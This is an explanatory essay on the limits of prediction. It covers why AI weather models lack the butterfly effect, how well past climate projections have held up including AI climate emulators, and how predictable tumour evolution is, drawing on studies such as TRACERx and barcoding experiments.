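In the second group, which included GraphCast, small differences did grow quickly at first, and the forecast horizon levelled off at about 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases. But this growth came from numerical noise, mostly due to the reduced precision of the graphics chips that run these models, and had little to do with thunderstorms or rain. The fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran two of the models on ordinary processors.

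A coarse grid does not fully explain the difference. Selz and Craig also ran ICON with grid cells 80 kilometres wide, which made its output about as smooth as that of most of the AI models, and it still showed the butterfly effect. They suspect the training data is the cause. ERA5 and similar records contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in the experiment, so an AI model has no examples of how such small differences grow. Most of these models are also trained to minimise their average error, which favours similar outputs for nearly identical starting conditions.

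Some newer AI models produce an ensemble of forecasts and learn how much the forecasts should differ. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, and NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines AI with physical equations. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved from smaller to larger weather patterns, as they should. But in NeuralGCM-ENS, the differences at scales of about 400 kilometres started out much too small and stayed too small.

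Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models in general struggle with the fast early growth of small errors. They used only one start date, the same one as Selz and Craig, and their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM-ENS, because the differences in the other three models were already about as large as they could get at that scale. Their other main finding is that those three models had realistic amounts of energy at small scales but did not pass it on to larger scales as the real atmosphere does.

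This fault hardly affects current forecasts. According to Selz and Craig, errors in today's starting conditions are large enough to grow directly in the large weather patterns, and AI models reproduce this growth well. They add that small-scale errors might matter more in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America, which can spoil forecasts for places downwind.

### Models that predict the past

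Hassanzadeh and colleagues investigated how AI models can forecast the weather so well without reproducing the butterfly effect. They began by training networks to calculate yesterday's weather from today's, using the same design and training data as ordinary AI weather models. They call the results backcasts.

Backcasting should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy the traces of earlier states. If someone pours cold milk into hot coffee and stirs it, the final temperature does not show where the milk went in. For heat spreading along a metal bar, a ripple in temperature shrinks in proportion to

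e^(−κk²t),

where t is time, κ measures how well the metal spreads heat, and k is larger for narrower ripples. A ripple half as wide has twice the k, so the exponent is four times as large. If a wide ripple shrinks to a tenth of its size in an hour, the narrower one shrinks to a ten-thousandth. A calculation that runs backwards reverses this, so a tiny error in the narrow ripple grows 10,000-fold in an hour. Even narrower ripples grow faster still, and the calculation soon blows up.

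The AI backcasts remained stable. With ERA5 data, they stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 6.5 days into the past, and the matching forecasts did so for 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern with data from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. Real observations regularly correct ERA5, which might have helped the backcasts, but PlaSim runs without such corrections.

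Hassanzadeh and colleagues then turned to a system whose equations they knew exactly. Lorenz proposed it in 1996 as a simple picture of weather on two scales. It has eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, arranged in a ring, and each is linked to 32 fast variables, written Y. With the settings in this experiment, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Ys linked to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10Yⱼ + Xᵢ

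The X variables represent large weather patterns, and the Y variables represent small, fast processes such as clouds. In each equation, the first term passes motion between neighbours and the second acts as friction. The number 20 represents a steady push that keeps the system going. The larger coefficients in the equation for Y make the small scales change and lose energy faster.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks of identical design on this system, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the X variables, while others received both X and Y. Their time steps were equivalent to about six hours, three hours or 36 minutes of real weather. The network with only X and the longest step had the coarsest data, much like a real AI weather model. The one with both X and Y and the shortest step had the complete data from the simulation.

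Networks trained on the coarsest data behaved like real AI weather models. They forecast the X variables well, could backcast, and had no butterfly effect. With complete data, the backcasts blew up, and small initial differences grew quickly at first, much as they do in the true equations. But the error in the forecasts of X was about seven times as large as with the coarsest data.

The explanation is that coarse-graining the training data removes the small scales, where errors grow fastest. A network can still learn from the remaining data how clouds usually affect the larger weather around them, without having to predict individual clouds. The network trained on complete data must also predict the small scales, and its errors there soon spread to the large ones. The coarse network is still chaotic, but the Lyapunov exponent of its X variables was about eight times smaller than in the true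 system, so its errors grow far more slowly.

The backcasts are also possible because the data leave out the smallest scales, and with them much of what makes the past hard to recover. They therefore do not break the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that differences such as those in the coffee even out and do not return by themselves. The backcasts are still less accurate than the forecasts and, like them, become unstable if they run long enough.

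Finally, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hour. Normally, the shorter-step networks only fill in the hours between the longer steps. When the team ran each network on its own, the useful range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. In the 1-hour network, small differences also grew faster than large ones and spread from small scales to larger ones, as in the butterfly effect.

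The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the result from the Lorenz system. The 24-hour network needs only about nine steps to reach the end of its useful range, while the 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach two days, and each step adds its own error. The 1-hour network also produces physically unrealistic results near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

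Lorenz networks trained only on X still had no butterfly effect with the shortest step, which helps to rule out the number of steps as the whole explanation. The experiments also count against measurement errors and averaging as explanations. The training data from PlaSim and the Lorenz system had no measurement errors, yet networks trained on coarse versions of these data still lacked the butterfly effect. Networks that minimised their average error did show behaviour similar to the butterfly effect when they had complete data. Measurement errors and averaging may still contribute in real AI weather models, but coarse data can remove the butterfly effect without them.

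The finding may also explain why AI forecasting works with so little data. An older method looked for a past day with almost the same weather as today's and assumed that the weather would develop in the same way. By one estimate, forecasters would have to wait about 10^30 years for a close enough match, yet AI models work with 40 years of records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that such estimates were based on the fast error growth that coarse data remove. AI models also don't need a match for the whole planet, because they can apply what they learn about storms in one region to another.

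### What this means for the atmosphere's own limit

Vonich and Hakim suggested that AI models may lack the butterfly effect because it matters less in the real atmosphere than in physics-based models. If small errors have little influence on large weather patterns, the true limit on forecasts could be a month or more. AI models without the butterfly effect forecast at least as well as physics-based models with it, which supports this view.

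The Lorenz experiment shows why that argument fails. The true equations have the butterfly effect, yet the networks that lacked it made the best forecasts. An AI model can therefore predict a system well and still misrepresent how small errors grow in it, so a twin experiment in an AI model such as Pangu-Weather cannot show that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

GraphCast is chaotic, so tiny adjustments to its starting conditions can lead to very different weather three weeks later. Someone who already knows the real weather can search these outcomes for one that matches it, so the 27.5-day hindcasts don't show that weather can be forecast that far ahead.

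Another twin experiment could test how much this matters. Researchers could run a detailed physics-based model twice, from states that differ only by a disturbance the size of a butterfly, until the two runs have completely different weather. They could then use Vonich and Hakim's method to look for a separate GraphCast starting state that leads to each outcome. If they found one for both, finding one for the real weather would not show that the real weather was predictable. Vonich and Hakim did not include this test in either paper.

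The case for a limit of roughly two weeks still rests on physics-based models, which only approximate clouds and other small processes. It would be stronger if more experiments used many start dates and the finest grids. But physics-based models are a better guide to the limit than AI models, because they reproduce the way small errors grow in storms and spread outwards, which AI models have so far failed to do. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that even this comparison relies on physics-based simulations, so a disagreement between the two kinds of model does not necessarily mean that the AI model is wrong.

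Current forecasts of the pressure pattern are useful for nine or ten days. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle to better forecasts once starting errors were about a tenth of their present size. If errors double once a day, reducing them that far would add a little over three days to the forecast.

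## What climate projections have got right, and where they may fail

Climate scientists can estimate how warm Julys will be in 2060, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 1 July that year. They can do this because the average temperature depends far less on today's weather than on how much energy the Earth gains and loses. Their projections of global temperature have a good record going back to the 1970s. Projections for single regions are much less certain, and AI models trained on past weather are often wrong about climates that differ from their training data.

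### Why climate can be projected when weather cannot

A weather forecast describes the atmosphere at a particular time, while a climate projection describes a distribution, such as how often a city will have days above 35°C over a 30-year period. Similarly, a Parisian in January cannot forecast the weather on 15 July, but she can be fairly sure that July will be warmer than January, because the northern hemisphere will receive more sunlight.

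Greenhouse gases also change the planet's energy balance. Beucler and colleagues write that climate projection aims to estimate how the statistics of the Earth system respond to changes in greenhouse gases, land use and aerosols (small airborne particles, many of which reflect sunlight). A projection therefore estimates the warming that would follow from a particular path of emissions, which depends on what people do.

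The simplest useful climate model has one summary variable, the average surface temperature. If carbon dioxide rises from a concentration C₀ to C, the Earth initially gains more energy than it loses. The difference, called the forcing, is approximately

F = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre.

Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration gives a forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Each further doubling adds the same amount. The surface then warms until the Earth loses as much energy as it gains. If each watt per square metre of forcing eventually causes 0.8°C of warming, a doubling causes 0.8 × 3.7, or about 3°C. Scientists call the eventual warming from a doubling the equilibrium climate sensitivity.

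The oceans take a long time to warm, so the planet has not yet caught up with the present forcing. While it warms by ΔT, the remaining imbalance is

N = F − ΔT/0.8.

Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, puts the imbalance at around 1.25 watts per square metre over the past decade, up from about 0.5 in the 2000s. In this simple model, closing a gap of 1.25 watts takes another 0.8 × 1.25 = 1°C of warming if the forcing stays constant. (If emissions stopped, the oceans and plants would absorb some of the carbon dioxide and the forcing would fall.)

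The 0.8 is the least certain number in the model. If nothing but temperature changed, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by only about 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, and clouds change too. If each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree through these feedbacks, the total warming is 1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f) degrees.

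| Feedback fraction f | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2.5°C |
| 0.67 | 3.0°C |
| 0.75 | 4.0°C |

A modest uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a large uncertainty about the warming, especially at the high end. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C for this warming and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Clouds account for much of the spread.

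### How past projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with later observations. The earliest projection dated from 1970 and the latest from the IPCC's 2001 report. The comparison covered only the years after each projection was published, up to 2017, so modellers could not have adjusted their models to fit the observations. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero.

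Ten of the 17 projections passed. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail even if the model's physics is right, because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. To separate errors in physics from errors in emissions, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing from human activity and multiplied by 3.7, which gives the warming implied at the time carbon dioxide doubles.

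Suppose a modeller assumed that forcing would rise by 1 watt per square metre and projected 0.5°C of warming, but forcing actually rose by 0.8 watts and the temperature by 0.4°C. Although the projection was 25 percent too high, warming per watt was 0.5°C in both the model and the real world. Doubling CO2 adds about 3.7 watts of forcing, so both imply 3.7 × 0.5 = 1.85°C of warming per doubling. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

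The best-known projections come from a 1988 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues, who ran one model with three emissions scenarios. According to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, last updated in January 2026, the world has warmed by 0.23°C per decade since 1984, while the high, middle and low scenarios projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C per decade. The middle scenario, which Hansen had called perhaps the most plausible, warmed about a quarter too fast, but Hausfather and colleagues found it consistent with observations once they accounted for the difference between the projected and actual forcing.

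This is strong evidence that the basic energy-balance reasoning works, because global temperature had shown no clear warming in the decades before 1970, and extending that trend would have missed the warming that followed. But the count of 14 out of 17 slightly overstates the models' success. Several projections are different scenarios from the same model, so they are not independent tests, and a short or noisy temperature record makes the test easier to pass. Some early models also benefited from errors that cancelled. They assumed that the planet warms at once, with no delay from the oceans, which made the modelled climate too responsive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

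### Is the world now warming faster than projected?

Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article by Zeke Hausfather, extends the comparison to newer models and to the record temperatures since 2023. Modelling centres run their models on the same scenarios in rounds called CMIP. The latest round, CMIP6, included some "hot models" with a sensitivity above 5°C. Hausfather also shows the results without the models that respond most strongly.

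| Models | Year of runs (approximate) | Warming since 1970, compared with observations | Recent observed warming, compared with the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMIP3 | 2004 | About the same | Above the range for trends starting in the early 2000s |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% faster | Above the range over the past 18 years |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | About 23% faster | Close to the average |
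| CMIP6, without the hottest | 2020 | Similar to observations | Within the range |

Much of the period since 1970 had already passed when the modellers ran these models, so only the later years test them as forecasts. Over the 15 years to 2025, the world warmed at about 0.4°C per decade. Hausfather thinks natural variation probably explains part of this, because the period began with a strong La Niña, the cool phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, and ended soon after an El Niño, the warm phase. He cites an estimate of 0.27°C per decade for human-caused warming. Between 1998 and 2012, by contrast, warming seemed to slow, but the gap between models and observations later mostly disappeared.

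The most recent temperatures do not settle whether climate projections are right, because an exceptionally strong El Niño is under way. *Global Temperatures Surpass 2 Degrees Above Pre-Industrial Levels for First Consecutive Week* (Baddour, 2026) reports that November 2026 was on track to be the warmest November on record. Hausfather projects about 1.52°C above pre-industrial levels for 2026 as a whole and 1.7°C for 2027, and gives 2027 a 96 percent chance of being the warmest year yet.

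Some scientists think the hot models may be right. *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) argues that sensitivity is high and that cooling from aerosols was still increasing between 1970 and 2005. Stronger aerosol cooling implies higher sensitivity, because it means that less net forcing produced the same warming. Suppose greenhouse gases add 3 watts of forcing and the world has warmed by 1.2°C. If aerosols take away 1 watt, the net forcing is 2 watts and the world has warmed by 0.6°C per watt. If they take away 1.5 watts, the net forcing is 1.5 watts and the world has warmed by 0.8°C per watt. Nobody measured past aerosol cooling well enough to rule out either possibility, so models with different sensitivities can fit the same history and project different amounts of future warming.

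A temperature record in 2026 would not be good evidence for Hansen's view, because Hausfather also gives a record a 67 percent chance, largely due to El Niño. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a study that graded climate models in a new way and favoured those that project more warming. The study estimates that existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C. Several more years of observations, including some after this El Niño fades, would be better evidence than one new grading method.

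### How much regional change is chance

A good projection of the global average can still be a poor guide to one city's climate over the next 30 years. To find out how much of a regional trend is chaotic variation, scientists run one model many times with the same emissions but slightly different starting states. Any differences between the runs in this "single-model large ensemble" come from chaos, as in a twin experiment.

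In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues at US research centres published 30 such runs, which started in 1920 with air temperatures that differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. Even over the 34 winters from 1979 to 2012, some runs cooled in parts of the northern continents where others warmed strongly.

Suppose a large ensemble of 30 runs gives an average warming of 1°C for a city over 30 years, and single runs differ from this with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. The average is then accurate to about 0.5/√30 = 0.09°C. But the real world will follow only one path, so the city should still prepare for anything between roughly 0 and 2°C. More runs would make the average more precise without narrowing that range. Knowing the current state of the ocean can help for a few years, but no forecast can remove this uncertainty over several decades.

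Large ensembles can also help expose model error. If the observed trend lies outside almost all of a model's runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and also reports a known failure of physics-based models. Between 1981 and 2014, the upper air over the tropics warmed almost twice as much in these models as in the real atmosphere, even when researchers gave them the observed sea temperatures. Other researchers have linked the fault to how the models represent clouds and rising air.

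If the model simulates too little natural variation, the range of its runs will be too narrow.

### Can a nearly correct model mislead?

Frigg and colleagues think that model error threatens some climate projections much more seriously. In their simulated fish pond, the freshman apprentice uses a well-known equation called the logistic map. If r is the fish population as a share of the maximum, next week's population is

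4r(1 − r).

The true law mixes in a small amount of a second formula:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

Giving both laws exactly the same starting population, 0.3, shows how little the difference matters at first and how much it matters later.

| Week | Freshman's law | True law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
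| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

Frigg and colleagues also repeated their eight-week ensemble forecast from 2,048 random starting distributions. The freshman's probabilities were roughly correct in only about a quarter of the cases and seriously misleading in almost half.

They then imagined a casino that takes bets on the fish population four weeks ahead, when the freshman's probabilities still look fairly good. The bettors know nothing that the casino does not. Each always bets on outcomes in a different range of the casino's probabilities, such as between 1 in 16 and 1 in 8. Most of the 2,048 simulated casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40. In a further test, the casino survived when it treated every outcome as at least 20 percent likely.

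The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin reply that the example does not apply to climate models. The freshman wants detailed probabilities for a population a few steps after a known starting point, whereas climate scientists mostly want to know how long-run averages respond to a change in forcing. They can also check a model's answer against physics, past climates and other models.

Frigg and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. In their example, the two sets of probabilities look alike again at weeks 16 and 32, as both settle into their long-run patterns. They answer that this need not happen in other systems, and that the real climate never settles because the forcing keeps changing. But they acknowledge that their mathematical argument for expecting similar failures in complex models is not a rigorous proof.

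Winsberg and Goodwin have the stronger argument about global temperature. The planet's energy balance limits how far the average can stray, and projections from imperfect models have held up for decades. Frigg and colleagues do not dispute that people are changing the climate. They mainly criticise UKCP09, a set of British projections on a grid of 5-kilometre squares that gave probabilities for details such as the temperature of London's hottest day in 2080. Their warning is convincing for projections like these, because nobody has a record of successful forecasts at that level of detail, and probabilities drawn from a range of model runs may be unreliable.

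### When the statistics themselves jump

The energy-balance model assumes that a little more forcing always causes a little more warming. Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, where a small extra push moves them into a different long-run state. A standard equation for this is

dx/dt = x − x³ + F,

where x describes the system and F is the forcing. Without forcing, the system can rest at −1 or +1. Suppose it starts at −1 and F rises slowly. At F = 0.3, the system has moved only to about −0.79. At F = 0.385, the lower resting state disappears and the system jumps to about +1.15. Reducing F to 0.3 again does not bring it back, because the upper state still exists. F would have to fall below −0.385.

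Scientists worry that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water northwards, could collapse. Northern Europe would then become much colder than projections based on gradual change suggest. The accuracy of past global temperature projections is little guide to this risk, because none of the projections that have been checked against observations covers a collapse.

There may be some warning before a tipping point, because a system should recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as it approaches one. In the equation, a small disturbance dies away at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at the start to about 0.9 at F = 0.3 and to zero at the tipping point. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen looked for this slowing in sea temperature records and estimated that the Atlantic circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues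 showed that other reasonable assumptions and datasets gave dates from 2050 to thousands of years from now. At present, scientists can explain why a tipping point might exist much better than they can predict when the climate will reach it.

### AI emulators outside their training climate

AI climate emulators learn to imitate the atmosphere, or a physics-based climate model, and run far faster than conventional models. Beucler and colleagues describe SamudrACE, an emulator that simulates about 1,500 years of atmosphere and ocean in a day on a single graphics chip. Emulators like this could make very large ensembles practical. But they must also work in a world warmer than any in the records, whereas AI weather models forecast from conditions similar to those in their training data.

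*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models from six groups. The groups trained them on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, then had them simulate 1979 to 2024 from the observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened.

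Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate of the training period more closely than a physics-based model did, although only the AI models had trained on ERA5. The AI models varied more in how well they captured warming, and most were too cold in the decade after training. Henn and colleagues also tested the models with oceans 2°C and 4°C warmer everywhere. In physics-based models, this makes the land warm even more than the sea. Two of the AI designs, NeuralGCM and DLESyM, came fairly close to this result, but in three models the land implausibly cooled.

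Baxter and colleagues found large differences between models even within the historical period. Land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014. Most runs of the physics-based models gave between 0.63 and 1.06°C of warming, while runs of the AI models ranged from 0.28°C of cooling to 1.18°C of warming. Some AI models also got trends right for the wrong reasons. Most of the AI models correctly simulated cooling in the upper atmosphere, although they were given no information about the changes in carbon dioxide and ozone that caused it.

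Another test used ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that does receive carbon dioxide as an input. It reproduced the warming over land when given the observed rise in carbon dioxide. When Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide constant but kept the observed sea temperatures, the warming disappeared. In a similar test, physics-based models still produce about two-thirds of the warming, because a warmer ocean heats the land. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together throughout the training data, so the emulator could not learn how much of the land warming each one caused.

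Training on simulations can fix part of this. Beucler and colleagues report that a related emulator, trained on simulations with one, two and four times today's carbon dioxide, correctly reproduced a climate with three times as much. But it failed when the researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. Its atmosphere adjusted fully within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed, violating conservation of energy. A later version, also trained on simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random, independently of sea temperature, separated the effects of the two much better, even for combinations it had not been trained on.

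The physics-based model that produced those simulations was an approximation, so an emulator that copies it perfectly will also copy its mistakes about clouds. Running the emulator thousands of times will not reveal those mistakes.

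## What repeated experiments and patient records show about predicting cancer

Statisticians can forecast fairly accurately how many people in a large country will develop bowel cancer next year, but an oncologist often cannot tell one of those patients whether the disease will return after treatment. In *Cancer Evolution Deemed Explicable Chain of Cause and Effect* (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News), Andrea Sottoriva, who studies how cancers evolve, said that mutations spread through a tumour according to natural laws, so their spread is theoretically predictable, like the movement of celestial bodies or the weather. However, eclipses can be predicted thousands of years ahead and storms only about ten days ahead. The main obstacles to predicting how tumours evolve seem to be chance mutations and unmeasured cells. Chaos may contribute too, but the evidence for it is weak.

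### Are tumours chaotic?

Immune cells attack a tumour, and the tumour in turn affects how many immune cells gather around it. Equations for this kind of feedback can behave chaotically. In a 1997 model, Voitikova, in *Strange Attractors in Immunology of Tumor Growth*, calculated the number of immune cells x and tumour cells y one time step after another. The tumour equation is

next y = y + αy − θy² − axy,

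where αy is growth, θy² is competition for food and oxygen, and axy is the number of cells that the immune system kills. At α = 2.7, both populations fluctuate chaotically, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.35 per step. But the value estimated from lymphoma in mice was only 1.3, and there the model settles into either a small dormant tumour or a large one. The chaos also depends on the model moving in jumps, which represent the delay in the immune response. A smooth model with only these two variables could not be chaotic.

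*Evolutionary unpredictability in cancer model systems* (Chattopadhyay, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fast growth makes a cancer's evolution inherently unpredictable. The researchers use the logistic map, the equation that the freshman apprentice used for the fish pond, with an adjustable growth rate. The map begins to oscillate when this rate passes 3 and becomes chaotic at about 3.57. Among human tumours grown in mice, many fast-growing childhood cancers had fitted growth rates above 3, while most of the lung and breast cancers used for comparison did not. The researchers also grew cells from a childhood cancer in six flasks for six weeks. The slow-growing cultures gained 7 new mutations on average, while the fast-growing ones gained 20 and varied more from flask to flask.

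The threshold of 3 probably doesn't apply to these tumours. A smooth logistic growth curve is never chaotic, whatever the growth rate, and the logistic map stops making sense above 4, where the population can become negative. Yet the median rate for one of the childhood cancers was 31. Cells that divide more often also gain more mutations, and chance alone makes larger counts vary more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they have not established a causal link.

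Nobody has shown that tumours in patients are chaotic. In *A Review of Mathematical and Computational Methods in Cancer Dynamics*, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2022) think chaos could be important in cancer, but point out that most data show cells at a single moment, which is not enough to tell chaos from chance.

### How likely is a resistant cell before treatment starts?

Chance mutations can make tumours unpredictable without any chaos. Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the mutation rate in cancer at between 10^-8 and 10^-7 per DNA letter per cell division. Suppose that a change to one particular letter makes a cell resistant to a drug. A tumour needs about N divisions to grow from one cell to N cells. If the mutation has a chance u of occurring at each division, the chance that it has occurred at least once is

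1 − (1 − u)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−uN).

| Cells in the tumour | Chance of a resistant cell if u = 10^-8 | Chance if u = 10^-7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 10 million | 10% | 63% |
| 100 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion (about a cubic centimetre) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An oncologist could therefore be almost certain that a tumour of a billion cells contains some resistant ones. She could not know how many, because that depends on when a copying error in a single cell made it resistant. If the error happened when the tumour had a million cells, that cell's descendants make up about a millionth of the tumour, or 1,000 cells in a billion. If it happened at 100 million cells, there are only about 10. If the drug kills all the other cells, the first tumour needs 20 doublings to return to a billion cells and the second needs about 27. If they double once a month, the second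 relapse comes about seven months after the first.

This calculation leaves out cell death. When cells die, a tumour needs more divisions to reach the same size, which generally raises the chance of resistance. The calculation also assumes that only one mutation matters. Paterson (2017) analysed a trial of combination chemotherapy in *Minimal models of invasion and clonal selection in cancer* and found far too many resistant cells to explain unless a single change could protect a cell against several drugs.

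### Running a tumour's evolution again

Biologists can measure how much chance matters by letting copies of the same cell population evolve separately. Before dividing the population, they use a virus to insert a short random piece of DNA, called a barcode, into each cell. The cell's descendants inherit the barcode, so sequencing later shows which lineages survived. If the same barcodes become most common in every copy, the cells carrying them were probably already resistant to treatment when the population was divided. If different barcodes become most common in different copies, resistance probably arose afterwards. If the population becomes resistant but the mix of barcodes stays the same, the cells have probably adapted without a heritable change.

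Oliveira, Milite and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic Heritability of Cell Plasticity Drives Cancer Drug Resistance*, did this with organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of cells that they grew from patients' bowel cancers. They treated three copies of one organoid line for 45 days with each of four targeted drugs, which block particular proteins that cancer cells need. For each drug, almost exactly the same barcodes became dominant in all three copies. Different drugs often favoured different lineages. One lineage stayed rare under some of the drugs, then became dominant when the researchers switched to another. Oxaliplatin, a standard chemotherapy drug, did not favour any lineage.

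Oliveira and colleagues call this evolution highly predictable because the starting population determined the winner. Someone who had watched the first two copies could predict the winner in the third. But sequencing found few mutations in the winners that could explain their resistance, so an oncologist with only the original cells might not have been able to pick them out. She also has no copies of a patient to watch first.

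Over longer periods, new mutations can change the result. Karlsson, Przybilla and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic evolution and stringent selection during preneoplasia*, disabled TP53, a gene that protects against cancer, in stomach organoids. They barcoded five cultures, divided each into three copies and followed them for over a year. In each culture, the same initially rare lineage came to dominate every copy, except for one copy in which a different lineage took over after gaining an extra piece of chromosome 8, which carries a gene that promotes growth.

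Other experiments have been less repeatable. In *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, thousands of lineages repeatedly did well under the same drug, but the correlation between repeats of the experiment was only 0.1 to 0.3. The drugs killed most cells, so which non-resistant lineages left survivors depended on chance. *Acquired resistance to combined BET and CDK4/6 inhibition in triple-negative breast cancer* reports that tumours in different mice had mostly different barcodes even before treatment, because different cells had taken hold in each animal.

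Much of this difference may be due to how many cells of each lineage enter each copy. If a lineage contributes m cells to each copy on average, the chance that a copy receives none is e^(−m). With m = 1, 37 percent of copies miss the lineage, and with m = 5, fewer than 1 percent do. Oliveira and colleagues put 2.5 million cells in each well, from at most about 5,000 lineages, so each lineage averaged at least 500 cells per well. When a few cancer cells spread to a new organ, the numbers are much smaller and chance matters more.

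### What patients' tumours have in common

Researchers compare many patients because they cannot rerun one patient's cancer. TRACERx, a group of British studies, takes samples from several parts of each tumour and uses their mutations to reconstruct its family tree. *Deterministic Evolutionary Trajectories Influence Primary Tumor Growth* (Turajlic, Xu and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,206 samples from 101 patients with kidney cancer. In 90 percent of the tumours, every sampled region had a fault in the same group of genes, centred on one called VHL. One tumour had acquired ten separate mutations in another gene, SETD2, which suggests that natural selection repeatedly favoured the same change.

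Turajlic and colleagues sorted the tumours into seven types. Those that acquired several important mutations early tended to spread fast, while highly branched ones progressed more slowly. *Tracking Nongenetic Evolution from Primary to Metastatic ccRCC* found that the types also differ in their surroundings, with few immune cells in tumours with a normal VHL gene and more in those driven by mutations in the BAP1 gene. The word "deterministic" in the 2018 paper's title means that patterns recur across patients, not that a tumour's present state fixes its future.

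The newest results from the lung study, published in *Evolutionary characterization of lung cancer metastasis* (Hessey, Bunkum and colleagues, 2026), show how much a single sample can miss. The researchers analysed 501 samples from 24 patients, taken between diagnosis and autopsy. In 62.5 percent of the patients, several groups of cells had left the original tumour and started new ones. More than half of the secondary tumours (metastases) they sampled had come from other metastases. In 83 percent of patients, the researchers found at least one mutation that helps cancer grow (a driver mutation) in the metastases but not in the original tumour.

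All of these patients had died after their cancer spread, so they do not represent people cured by surgery. None of the mutations found only in metastases would have pointed to a licensed lung cancer drug, which suggests that a sample of the original tumour can still help doctors choose a drug. *A Roadmap to Transform Lung Cancer Outcomes* also reports that the mix of cell groups in an untreated lung tumour can help predict when and how the disease will return.

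The cells that cause a relapse are sometimes missing from every earlier sample. *Cancer evolution and multi-omic profile of relapsed colorectal liver metastases after treatment* traced each patient's relapse to a single group of cells, and in seven of nine patients found that group only in the relapse samples. The group may have arisen by chance after the first samples were taken, or the data may have been incomplete because nobody sampled the part of the tumour that contained it. Sequencing alone is often not enough to determine which happened. This is one reason to keep measuring a tumour and adjust treatment as it changes, as doctors do in adaptive therapy.

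### Can anyone predict the next mutation?

Most patients have their tumours sequenced only once, but comparing tumours from many patients can still give clues about the order of mutations. If some tumours have mutation A alone and others have both A and B, but none has B alone, then A probably comes first. Researchers use cancer progression models to apply this reasoning to many mutations at once, treating each patient as another run of the same process.

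Hosseini, Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the predictability of cancer evolution*, used such models to compare 15 types of cancer. They concluded that cancer evolution is "remarkably predictable" because only a small fraction of the possible paths are feasible. But a small fraction can still include many paths. For example, ten mutations can occur in 3,628,800 orders. If five of them must all come before the other five, 14,400 orders remain, or 0.4 percent of the total.

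Ramon Diaz-Uriarte, a co-author of that study, was more doubtful in *Every which way?* (Diaz-Uriarte and Vasallo, 2019). He and Vasallo tested four progression models on simulated tumours whose true histories they knew. The models predicted the paths well only if they had thousands of tumours to learn from and every further driver mutation helped the cancer. They did poorly when mutations that helped the cancer separately could harm it together, which is probably common in real cancers. In several of 22 real data sets, the best model estimated that tumours follow only a few paths. But when he and Vasallo repeated the analysis on random resamples of the same patients, most of the predicted paths proved very unreliable.

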